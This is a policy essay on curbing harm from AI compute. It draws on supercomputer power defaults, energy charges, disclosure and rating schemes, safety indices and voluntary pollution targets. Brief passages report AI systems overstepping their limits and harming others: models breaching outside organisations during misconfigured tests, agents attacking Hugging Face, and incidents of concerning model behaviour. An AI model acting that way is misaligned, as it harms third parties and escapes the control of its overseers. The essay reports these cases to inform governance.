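ARCHER2 is Britain's national supercomputer, which more than 3,000 researchers use for work such as climate modelling and materials science. In the winter of 2022–23, when Britain feared power shortages, its operators lowered the default processor speed from 2.25 to 2.0 gigahertz and turned off a feature that let processors run faster. Users could reverse the change for any job. The operators also automatically restored the higher speed for programs they expected the change to slow by more than 10%.

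*Emissions and energy efficiency on large-scale high performance computing facilities* (Jackson, Simpson and Turner, 2023) reports that average power fell from 3,010 to 2,530 kilowatts, or 16%. In tests, the lower speed reduced energy use per task by 7% to 20% and performance by 5% to 26%. The paper does not give an opt-out rate, but the test programs that slowed by less than 10% drew roughly 15% to 25% less power, so a 16% fall across the machine suggests that much of the work stayed at the lower speed.

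ARCHER2's total electricity use fell as well as its energy use per task, partly because it did less work each hour. One materials-science program ran at 93% of its former speed and used 88% as much energy per task. A machine that ran only this program would draw 0.93 × 0.88, or 82%, of its former power while completing 7% fewer tasks per hour. ARCHER2 was over 90% full before and after the change and had a fixed number of processors, so users could not respond to lower energy costs by adding more. An AI company could use the money or power it saved to run more chips.

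The change is still one of the better precedents for a compute default because it saved a large amount of power within weeks and the operators exempted the jobs it would have slowed most. But researchers on ARCHER2 were not racing to sell a product, and a slower job usually delayed their work without reducing their revenue.

### Rewards for efficient users on Fugaku

Fugaku, a supercomputer run by the Japanese research institute RIKEN, combined a default with a reward. RIKEN (2025) describes three controls. One puts unused processor cores into a low-power state and is on by default. Users can also select an "eco" mode, which switches off part of each processor, and a "boost" mode, which makes the processors run faster. Both are off by default.

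From April 2023, research groups could also earn points by using less power than the standard. Their points are equal to:

node-hours used × (standard power − the group's power) ÷ standard power

A node-hour is the use of one of the machine's computers for an hour. If a group uses 1,000 node-hours at 80 watts when the standard is 100, it earns 200 points. The group can later spend these points on time in a priority queue, where ordinary jobs waited less than an hour on average, compared with 9 to 23 hours elsewhere. Groups that use more power than the standard earn no points but are not penalized.

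Most users who did not earn points were not paying attention and left the default alone, using it without any other control in 91.5% of jobs in the first earning period and 93.2% in the second. Only about 2% to 4% of all jobs ran with no power control. Groups that earned points experimented more, because the reward gave them a reason to look for something better than the default. The share of their jobs that combined eco and boost modes without the default control rose from 3% in the first period to 27.5% in the second.

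Their behaviour changed when they spent the points. In the priority queue, most groups switched off all power controls for most of their jobs, although the same groups kept using them elsewhere. They had earned scarce time on a fast machine and wanted to get the most from it. An AI developer racing to finish a model has a similar incentive nearly all the time.

In a separate presentation, RIKEN (2025) reported that average power per node fell from 97.7 watts in the first half of the 2023 financial year to 94.1 in the second, and reported a 6.86% reduction from the previous year. No comparable machine ran without the scheme, so changes in the mix of jobs could explain part of the fall. Lower average power also does not guarantee lower energy use, because a slower job may run longer. The scheme was still running in 2025, according to RIKEN's *Executing high performance and energy efficient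 jobs on supercomputer Fugaku* (2025).

The reward for saving power was more computing time, which makes sense for a public laboratory that wants more science from each unit of electricity. It would be a poor way to reduce the danger from frontier AI, since a developer that became more efficient would receive more compute. *Scoring and Gamification to Encourage Sustainable Use of Compute Clusters* (2026) proposes a score with a similar problem, because a user could earn high marks while using a great deal of compute. The score gives 40% of the marks for keeping reserved hardware busy, 40% for choosing less-used chips, and 20% for running jobs when the electricity is cleaner.

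### Charging for energy and carbon

Telling users how much energy their jobs consume may achieve little unless they also pay for it. In *Core Hours and Carbon Credits*, Kamatar, Bauer and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of high-performance computers and found that 73% knew how many node-hours their jobs took, but only 27% knew how much energy. When choosing a machine, 46% called performance very important and 12% said the same of energy efficiency.

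Ninety people then played a scheduling game in which they assigned jobs to four machines. Some paid for running time, some paid the same way but also saw each job's energy use, and others paid a charge based on energy. The charge was the average of the energy a job used and the energy it would have used at the processor's full rated power. If a one-hour job used 200 watt-hours on a processor rated at 300 watts, the user paid for 250 watt-hours. Including the rated power discourages users from reserving a machine and leaving it idle.

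| What players faced | Average energy used (kWh) | Average jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for time | 3,262 | 14.5 |
| Charge for time, with energy use shown | 3,142 | 14.9 |
| Charge for energy | 1,928 | 9.7 |

Showing players their energy use made no significant difference, while charging them for it cut consumption by about 40%. Much of the saving came from players completing fewer jobs. Average energy use divided by average jobs completed fell by only about 12%, from 225 kWh per job under the time charge to 199 under the energy charge. Players who paid for energy chose more efficient machines, but they may also have had a tighter budget, because the researchers could not convert the allowance for the time charge exactly into one for the energy charge.

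What the charge measures also matters. Kamatar and colleagues designed a second charge, based on carbon, that counts the emissions from a machine's electricity and a share of those from making it. That share is largest when the machine is new. If making a machine caused 1,000 kilograms of emissions, its users would be charged for 400 in the first year, 240 in the second and 144 in the third.

In a simulation where users always picked the cheapest machine, they consumed 328 megawatt-hours under the energy charge and 491 under the carbon charge, which sent them to older, less efficient machines. The total emissions assigned to their work were 29% lower under the carbon charge, but emissions from electricity were almost twice as high. Whether actual emissions fell overall would depend on whether keeping old machines busy led computing centres to buy fewer new ones. A regulator that taxed compute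 as a proxy for harm could also get unintended results if developers shifted to whatever the tax measured least well.

### Defaults for users and defaults for developers

A default setting in an AI product can change how much compute requests take. Suppose a quick answer uses 1 unit and an answer with long reasoning uses 10. If long reasoning is the default and 90% of requests use it, the average is 9.1 units. If making the quick answer the default reduces that share to 30%, the average falls to 3.7 units. Users have little at stake in most requests, so this kind of default could have a large effect.

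The developer chooses the default, and its interests depend on how it charges. A company that sells flat monthly subscriptions saves money when users accept quick answers, while one that charges for every token earns more from long ones. Either could use the chips freed by shorter answers to train another model, so its total compute would not fall. A default can reduce harm more directly by changing what a system does, for example by making an agent ask permission before it spends money or deletes files. This lowers the harm per unit of compute, provided users don't approve every request without reading it.

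A default for developers would have to influence people who know the subject and have much more to lose. For example, a government could announce that developers should wait 30 days between finishing safety tests and releasing a model unless they file a notice to release it sooner. If the delay cost a developer $3 million a day, waiting the full 30 days would cost $90 million, while filing the notice might take a lawyer an afternoon. The developer would be unlikely to wait out of inertia.

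The government could make leaving the default harder by requiring the chief executive to sign the notice and publish the reasons. That might work, mainly because the company would fear embarrassment or a later lawsuit. The government would also learn which developers were in a hurry, which it would not learn from an ordinary default. It could also combine a default with a compulsory minimum. *A Green(er) World for A.I* (2023) suggests this for energy, with a guaranteed level of efficiency and some freedom to choose above it. It warns that when users can choose between queues, they may misstate their needs to get the fastest machines. Developers asked to justify a shorter wait would be tempted to do the same.

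Defaults are more promising inside a developer, where individual engineers make many small decisions under time pressure. Anthropic's models breached outside organisations in 2026 during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. If test systems had no internet access unless an engineer enabled it, an engineer who forgot a setting would more often leave the model contained. The company would lose little by adopting this default and would not need to know in advance which tests were dangerous.

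## Does peer comparison change what firms and AI developers do?

A default influences people who pay little attention to a choice. Peer comparison can also influence those who pay close attention, because they learn how their conduct compares with their peers'. Public ratings have led some polluters and employers to behave better. Ratings of AI developers have led to some new disclosures, but there is little evidence that they have made developers act more safely.

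### Someone has to hold the data

Peer comparison is possible only if somebody has compute figures for every developer. It therefore loses the main advantage of a compute target, which a regulator can announce without knowing what any developer uses. In the four-developer example, comparing compute would also achieve nothing, because all four use 10 units and each would learn that it was average. The regulator would have to compare harm per unit to single out the careless pair, and that is harder to observe.

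One way around this is to let developers report on themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both published voluntary reports in the same week in September 2026, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Anthropic said that 6% to 12% of its computing resources, depending on the task, went to safety monitoring. OpenAI described six incidents in which its models behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. Nobody can use these reports to rank the two companies, because they cover different things. A ranking by number of reported incidents would also place OpenAI below a company that had just as many but did not disclose them.

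A common format would make the reports comparable, but it would not make developers report truthfully. If a developer receives the comparison only in a private letter, it has little reason to lie but also little reason to act on the letter. Publishing the comparison gives developers more reason to improve, but also more reason to lie.

Developers could instead send their figures to a trusted intermediary that tells each one only its rank or the group's average. In a small group, even an average can reveal a lot about the other members. A developer that uses 12 units and learns that the average of four is 10 can work out that its three rivals use 28 between them. Competition law may also restrict these exchanges. American antitrust guidance for health care, withdrawn in 2023, treated surveys of prices and costs as safe only if, among other conditions, at least five providers contributed to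 each statistic, so a survey of four AI developers would not have qualified.

With some cryptography, the developers would not need to show the intermediary their figures. Each splits its figure into four random parts (12 might become 5, 9, −7 and 5), keeps one and sends one to each rival. Every developer then adds up its parts and announces the sum. The four sums add up to the group's total, and no single developer learns another's figure. But the method cannot detect false figures. If a developer enters 8 instead of 12, the average falls and everyone else looks worse.

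Outsiders can compile ratings from public documents without developers' cooperation, but these ratings can cover only what companies choose to publish, and frontier developers publish little about compute.

### Why comparisons work, and how they can backfire

Comparison with peers can change behaviour by showing what is normal. A developer that is unsure how much safety testing is enough may take its rivals' practice as a guide. A published comparison also affects the developer's reputation. Engineers can use it to choose an employer, customers to choose a supplier, and investors to judge the risk of lawsuits or new laws.

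These groups do not all want developers to protect outsiders. Business customers care whether a model will leak their data, but may not care whether it helps someone attack another company. Investors may welcome a large compute budget as a sign that a developer will stay ahead of its competitors.

Comparisons can also make good performers worse, which psychologists call the boomerang effect. In an experiment reported in 2007, Wesley Schultz and colleagues told 290 Californian households how their electricity use compared with their neighbours'. Heavy users cut back, but light users used more. Most of that increase disappeared when the researchers added a smiling face to the light users' message as a sign of approval.

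The example with two keen developers shows how the boomerang effect could change the harm from AI compute. Without regulation, the two keen developers use 12 units each and the other two use 8, so the average is 10. If a comparison moves everyone halfway to the average, they use 11 and 9, and total compute stays at 40. Total harm falls from 88 to 84 if the keen developers are the careless ones, causing harm of 3 per unit against 1 for the others, but rises from 72 to 76 if those rates are reversed.

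Rating companies against a fixed standard reduces this problem because a company that is better than average can still get a poor grade. But people will still rank the grades, so the best company in a poor group may feel safe.

### What happened when governments published data on firms

The best-known disclosure scheme is the Toxics Release Inventory in the United States. A 1986 law requires factories above a certain size to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. The government published the first figures in 1989. James Hamilton found in 1995 that the reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen reported that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

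Reported releases fell by almost half over about a decade, but the inventory does not account for all of that decline. Other environmental rules tightened in the same years, and factories estimated their own releases. A factory that used slightly less of a chemical could also fall below the reporting threshold and drop out of the figures while still polluting. Lori Bennear calculated in 2008 that such thresholds might explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. A compute register with a threshold would have the same weakness, since a developer could split a training run or keep it just below the threshold.

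Matthew Johnson's 2020 study of workplace safety provides stronger causal evidence. From 2009, the American safety regulator issued press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, about $40,000 in most regions. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise similar, so Johnson could compare what happened around each. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. He estimated that the regulator would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

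These employers were responding to the risk of bad publicity rather than to a ranking. The threat was credible because inspectors had visited the workplaces and found the violations themselves. A government could publicise AI developers' safety failures in the same way, but it would first need the power to look for them. The local effect might carry over well to AI, since a handful of companies watch each other closely and hire from the same pool of staff.

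Indonesia came closer to a true comparison in 1995, when its environmental agency began rating 187 factories by colour, from gold for the best through green, blue and red to black for the worst. About two-thirds failed to meet the legal standard at first. The agency publicly praised the best factories and gave the others six months to improve before naming them. Jorge García, Thomas Sterner and Shakeb Afsah estimated in 2007 that two standard measures of organic water pollution fell by about 32%, and that factories that had complied poorly before responded most clearly.

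A private warning period could suit AI because it gives a developer time to fix a dangerous weakness before outsiders learn of it. But the Indonesian agency had discharge data for each factory and legal limits to compare the data with. AI regulators have no such data on the harm from each developer's compute use, and no legal limits on that harm.

### Private rankings among nuclear operators

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare with the rest. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the system, takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious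 accident at any plant could ruin them all.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the nearest precedent for a trusted intermediary, but its power came only partly from embarrassing executives in front of their peers. Companies' insurance costs also depended partly on their INPO ratings, and the federal regulator could close a plant. In 1987 the regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the plant had not improved enough. After the shutdown, INPO's president wrote a severe letter to the owner's board, and the company's top managers soon left.

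Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, but the government also tightened its rules over the same period. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group. INPO's ratings are also secret, so outsiders can't easily study them.

AI developers share one of the conditions that helped INPO, since a disaster caused by one company could lead to strict rules for all of them. But most nuclear operators in INPO's early years were regional monopolies that lost nothing by teaching each other. A frontier developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its training methods might lose its technical lead. Inspectors employed by a neutral body could reduce that risk, though they would need to understand the newest systems.

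### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathers public documents, news reports and test results and sends each company a survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They consider 37 indicators and choose how much weight to give each. The overall score averages the six area grades, with 4 points for an A and none for an F.

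| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 | No |

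The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, and Meta failed, according to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Meta's grade has therefore risen from an F to a D+.

The five companies that answered the 2026 survey took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but the answers also give graders evidence they would not otherwise have. Whether a company answers is one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics. The effect is small, because each of these indicators is one of ten in one of six areas and, with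 equal weights, would count for less than 2% of the total.

Graders also depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. The institute admits that it cannot verify these claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety, so a developer could raise its grade by describing its existing practices better.

The leading companies all retreated from safety commitments despite the ranking. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. These four still took the top four places, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A company does not fall in a ranking when its closest rivals weaken their commitments too. The grades measure companies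 against a fixed standard, so they should have reflected the retreat, but only OpenAI's fell.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured what companies disclose, not how safe they are. Each of 13 companies could earn one point for disclosing each of 100 pieces of information about its main model, such as the source of its training data or the energy it used. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. This was the third edition, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described it as the latest in October 2026.

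The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of that fall came from changes in which companies took part, so the six companies present in all three editions give a better comparison.

| Score out of 100 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | +27 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | +41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +10 |
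| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −23 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 | +7 |

For these six, the fall in 2025 was 11 points instead of 17. Much of it may reflect harder questions. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports stricter requirements for several of them. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its compute.

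The table shows the pattern a boomerang effect would produce. The two companies with the lowest scores in 2023 improved most, while the two with the highest ended up at the bottom. But a company that scores unusually high or low in one year will often move back towards the middle without any outside influence. Meta also changed its approach to publishing research and did not release a technical report for its Llama 4 model. With only six companies and questions that changed between years, nobody can separate these explanations.

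Wan and colleagues suggest another reason why companies might settle in the middle. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. They may want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a high one. If so, a public rating could bring the worst performers up to an acceptable level but would not make anyone compete to be best.

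### Can the ratings take credit for any change?

The clearest effects appeared when the transparency researchers dealt directly with companies. In 2024 they asked each developer to submit a report, and companies released new information relevant to about 17 indicators on average. Several disclosed for the first time how much compute they had used in training. Because the companies wrote these reports for the index, the index very probably caused the disclosures.

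In 2025 the researchers showed each company its initial score and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Some of the rise came only from correcting the researchers' mistakes, but the exchange was too short for a new law or business strategy to explain much of it.

These effects faded as companies lost interest. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. The safety index has had a similar problem. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed survey answers from five leading companies, but xAI did not answer the next survey. A company that dislikes its grade can stop cooperating, whereas an Indonesian factory or an American employer could not opt out.

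Meta's improvement is harder to credit to the safety index. Meta published a more detailed safety framework, but the institute notes that several companies did so as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework whether or not the index rates them. The index already rates most leading developers, so there is no comparable group of unrated companies to show what would have happened without it.

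Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on each company's own priorities, not on industry-wide incentives. Transparency scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which suggests that peer pressure was weak. Customers may have mattered more, since companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored on average more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Business buyers take on some of a model's risks and may ask harder questions before signing a contract.

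The researchers could test the index's influence by showing each company its initial scores on only a random half of the indicators, and later comparing new disclosures between the two halves. Each company would serve as its own comparison, which matters because there are so few companies.

### What developers object to

Mistral says that the safety index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes models that anyone can download and change, while most of its higher-graded rivals keep theirs closed. The objection is partly fair, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that runs on other people's computers. But those limits also make the model harder to control, so a safety rating should reflect them. Mistral also scored only 18 on the transparency index, which assessed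 one of its closed models, so a bias against open models cannot explain that score.

Google objected to disclosing figures for the operations used in training. It told Wan and colleagues that these figures, combined with details such as a model's size and design, could reveal trade secrets to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its methods. Anthropic gave a general answer about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators.

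Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute behind their final training runs. IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million and Writer at $7–8 million, so they had less to lose than a frontier developer. Anthropic and OpenAI earned no points for compute. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that, by outside estimates, used the most compute. Public documents therefore cannot be used to compare frontier developers' compute.

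A private ranking would address much of Google's concern. Google already endorses a Frontier Model Forum method for counting training compute, so the forum's members could submit comparable figures to a neutral body and receive only their rank. But the forum does not include xAI or the Chinese developers. If they stayed out, a member with a high rank might worry less about its own compute than about the rivals missing from the ranking.

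### When a compute ranking encourages more compute

A household that learns it uses more electricity than its neighbours may feel wasteful, but a developer that tops a list of compute users may present the result to investors as an achievement. Compute is a sign of strength as well as a source of danger, and AI companies already compete for places in public rankings. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that one of Anthropic's models had overtaken one of Google's on a capability index that both companies cite. That index ranks capability rather than compute, so it is only an analogy, but a league table of compute could easily become a similar contest.

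In the four-developer example, suppose a published ranking makes each extra unit of compute worth 1 more to a developer because it impresses investors. The marginal benefit is then 11 − *x*, and each developer uses 11 units instead of 10. Total harm rises from 80 to 88. All four increase their compute by the same amount, so nobody moves up the ranking or gains status. Welfare falls from 120 to 110, which doubles the loss from having no regulation.

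Developers could not use a private ranking in advertising unless they leaked their results. Even so, a developer that learned it ranked third in compute use might buy more chips to catch up. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) avoided this problem because it ranked operators on safety, so a higher rank meant less danger to others.

A regulator could instead rank developers by the share of compute they spend on safety, as in Anthropic's figure of 6% to 12%. This would reward safety work but could still increase total compute. A developer that spends 1 of its 10 units on safety could double its share to 20% by adding 1.25 units of safety work, bringing its total to 11.25. That would be worthwhile if the work made its models much safer. But the developer could reach the same share without the extra compute by relabelling ordinary testing as safety work, so someone would need to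 check how it classified its chip use.

None of the studies above tested whether peer comparison changes AI developers' use of compute. The experiment on comparisons involved households, the government schemes dealt with pollution and workplace safety, and neither AI index ranks companies by compute use. The evidence on firms gives some reason to expect a response to ratings of safety that inspectors can verify, but no reason to assume that developers would use less compute if they were ranked on it.

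## Do voluntary limits hold when rivals gain by breaking them?

A developer that cuts back to improve its rating may lose customers to rivals that don't. A government can counter this by threatening to charge the whole group if it misses a shared target. In theory the threat alone can be enough, and in one experiment it nearly always was when group members could talk to each other. AI developers held back several times in 2026 without such a threat, mostly after their own systems had misbehaved. These pauses probably delayed compute use more than they reduced it.

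### How one developer's restraint rewards the others

Frontier AI has only a few leading developers. If one limits its compute use, its customers and engineers may move to the others, and each rival then has more to gain from extra compute. Farming is different because one farm's harvest hardly affects the price of grain, so a farmer who uses less fertiliser does not make fertiliser more valuable to the neighbours.

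The four-developer example has so far left out how one developer's restraint affects its rivals. Suppose now that each unit of compute a developer gives up raises the marginal benefit of each rival's compute by 0.2. The table shows the private benefit of a developer deciding whether to keep to a voluntary limit of 8 units.

| | All three rivals use 10 units | All three rivals use 8 units |
|---|---|---|
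| Benefit from using 8 units | 48 | 57.6 |
| Benefit from using the most profitable amount | 50 (10 units) | 62.7 (11.2 units) |
| Reward for exceeding the limit | 2 | 5.1 |

All four developers are better off if everyone uses 8 units of compute than if everyone uses 10, but each does better still if it breaks the limit while the others keep to it. A developer gains more than twice as much from breaking the limit when its rivals keep to it as when they don't. Part of the shared gain from the limit would come from customers, because competition would be weaker, so competition law may forbid the agreement.

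Restraint by a single developer can also fail to reduce total harm. If one careful developer alone cuts back to 8 units, each of its three rivals expands to about 10.3. Total compute falls from 40 units to 38.9, but total harm stays at 80 because two of the rivals are careless.

A leader that slowed down could instead take some pressure off its rivals, who may be hurrying because they fear falling further behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company which is ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing induces others to race.

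Amodei also describes a way for competition to spread good practices. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters. This approach seems better suited to safety practices than to compute limits, since engineers often want more computing power.

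### A target with a charge behind it

*Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) proposed a way to make a group of polluters meet a target for total pollution without charging any of them. The regulator announces the target and lets the group meet it voluntarily. If the group succeeds, the regulator repeats the offer the next year. If it fails, the regulator investigates each polluter to find the right rate for a permanent collective charge, then imposes the charge.

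Suppose the target in the original four-developer example, which has no rivalry, is a total harm of 60. Meeting it reduces each careful developer's private benefit by 0.5 a year and each careless developer's by 4.5. If the charge applied only to harm above 60, developers would do best to ignore the target for a year. They would keep that year's benefit, cut back once the charge began, and never pay anything.

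Segerson and Wu therefore start the charge at a level below the target. If it starts at 59 and the rate is 1 per unit of harm, each developer pays 1 a year for ever, even after total harm has fallen to 60. At a discount rate of 10%, those payments are worth 10 today, which is more than the 4.5 a careless developer could save by ignoring the target for a year. The highest starting point that works is:

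target − (discount rate × yearly cost of complying ÷ rate of the charge)

The careless developers have the highest cost, so the result is 60 − (0.1 × 4.5 ÷ 1), or 59.55. At any starting point up to that level, each developer is willing to do its share if it expects the others to do theirs. The regulator then reaches the optimum without collecting anything or having to investigate anyone.

Free riding can undermine a voluntary target even when missing it would trigger a charge. Suppose the charge would start at 50, so that missing the target would cost each developer 10 a year. One careless developer could keep using 10 units while the other careless one cut back to 5 and the careful ones to 7.5 each. Total harm would still meet the target of 60, and those three would rather make the extra cuts than trigger the charge. But welfare would be only 121.25, compared with 130 at the optimum and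 120 without regulation. Segerson and Wu prove that when compliance costs differ, no starting point rules this out, because a threat strong enough to make the developer with the highest costs comply leaves the others willing to do more than their share.

Every developer might also do nothing. If no others cut back, a careless developer would have to go from 10 units to 3.3 to meet the target alone. That would cost it about 22 a year, and it would rather pay the charge. Starting the charge at 40 would make meeting the target alone just worthwhile, but it would also allow more free riding.

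Both problems disappear if the charge is retroactive, covering the year in which the group missed the target. The regulator can then start it at 60. Developers can no longer ignore the target for a year without being charged, so they face the same incentives as if the charge had applied from the beginning. They use 9 and 7 units, and nobody pays. However, a retroactive charge is harder to collect in an industry where companies start up, merge or close within a few years.

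The scheme delays the regulator's need for individual information but does not remove it. Segerson and Wu assume that the regulator could learn each polluter's characteristics at a reasonable cost if it had to. An AI regulator might never learn which developers are careless, and developers that knew this would have less reason to believe the threat. The regulator would also have to measure total harm or, as a rougher substitute, total compute.

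A compute target has one advantage over a charge for catastrophic harm, since the group can miss the target before any disaster happens. Segerson and Wu show that a charge large enough to bankrupt a polluter still works as a threat if the polluter can afford to comply. A developer would give up 4.5 to avoid losing everything it owns.

Rivalry requires a stronger threat. If a year's head start were worth 50 to a developer instead of 4.5, the charge would have to cost it at least 5 a year forever and start at 55 or lower. Even that might not deter a developer that expected its lead to be permanent.

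### What groups did under threat

*An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2006) tested voluntary pollution limits with 138 participants at Cornell University. Participants played in groups of six. Each could emit up to 20 units without losing income, or 120 per group, but the group's target was 72. If a group missed the target, every member paid a collective charge for three rounds, and then the group could try again to meet the target voluntarily.

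The level at which the charge would start varied between versions of the experiment. In one version it depended on how badly the group had missed the target, falling by one unit for each unit above 72. This gave players a reason to cut back even if they expected the others not to. In another version the groups could talk for up to five minutes at a time, but could not make threats or offer side payments.

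| Level at which the charge would start | Could players talk? | Rounds out of 18 in which each of the four groups met the target voluntarily | Share of the possible welfare gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | No | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 79.9% |
| 50 | No | 0, 5, 18, 0 | 75.4% |
| Lower the more the group missed the target | No | 0, 0, 0, 14 | 82.4% |
| 50 | Yes | 18, 14, 18, 18 | 98.3% |
| 72, with a charge in every round | No | Not applicable | 81.5% |

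Eight of the twelve groups that could not talk never met the target voluntarily, even though the penalty for missing it exceeded what a player saved by ignoring it. Ignoring the target for a round saved a player about 6,700 tokens. With a starting level of 66, missing the target cost each player 45,000 tokens over the next three rounds, even if the group then emitted exactly 72 units.

The groups failed even though about four in five players cut back enough in the first round of the policy. If each player has a four-in-five chance of cooperating, all six players in a group cooperate only about a quarter of the time, and all four in a smaller group do so 41% of the time. Suter and colleagues suspected that most of the remaining players had miscalculated rather than mistrusted their partners. In games with a starting level of 66, average emissions in the voluntary rounds rose from 14.8 units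 per player in the first half of the game to 17.3 in the second, as players learned that others were not cooperating.

When players could talk to each other, only one group missed the target, and that was because a player typed the wrong number and later apologised. There was little free riding, although the theory allows for a great deal. The published article, *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010), also describes communication and the severity of the threatened charge as critical to the outcome.

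Even the groups that failed in the voluntary stage did about as well as those that paid the charge from the start, because the charge then took effect. AI developers have no such charge to fall back on. They could talk to each other as far as competition law allows. But the players had identical costs, the organisers counted emissions exactly, and nobody gained from a partner's restraint, so the near-perfect result with communication is probably too optimistic for an industry of rivals.

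### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. None limited compute, and companies faced no penalty for breaking them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024.

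The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. They averaged 17% on this measure, and eleven scored zero.

These scores measure public evidence rather than conduct. A company may have good reasons not to disclose its defences against theft, and some of the eleven mostly do not develop models. The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because a company gets full credit for a practice it would have adopted anyway. Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the commitments, which were vague and created no way to monitor what companies did. In the terms of Segerson and Wu's model, the White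 House had no measurable target, so it could not have told whether the group had fallen short.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish policies on how they would assess severe risks and when they would act on them. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* noted that no binding American rule ensured they would follow through. These policies affect competition more than the earlier promises did, because a developer that acts on one may have to stop work while its competitors continue.

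The clearest case of a developer weakening a limit because of its rivals is Anthropic's policy change in February 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Two evenly matched developers could therefore both follow this rule and continue development without adequate safeguards. A pause would be likely only when one company was far ahead, which is also when it would lose least by pausing.

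### What developers gave up in 2026

The pauses began after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had suspended deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

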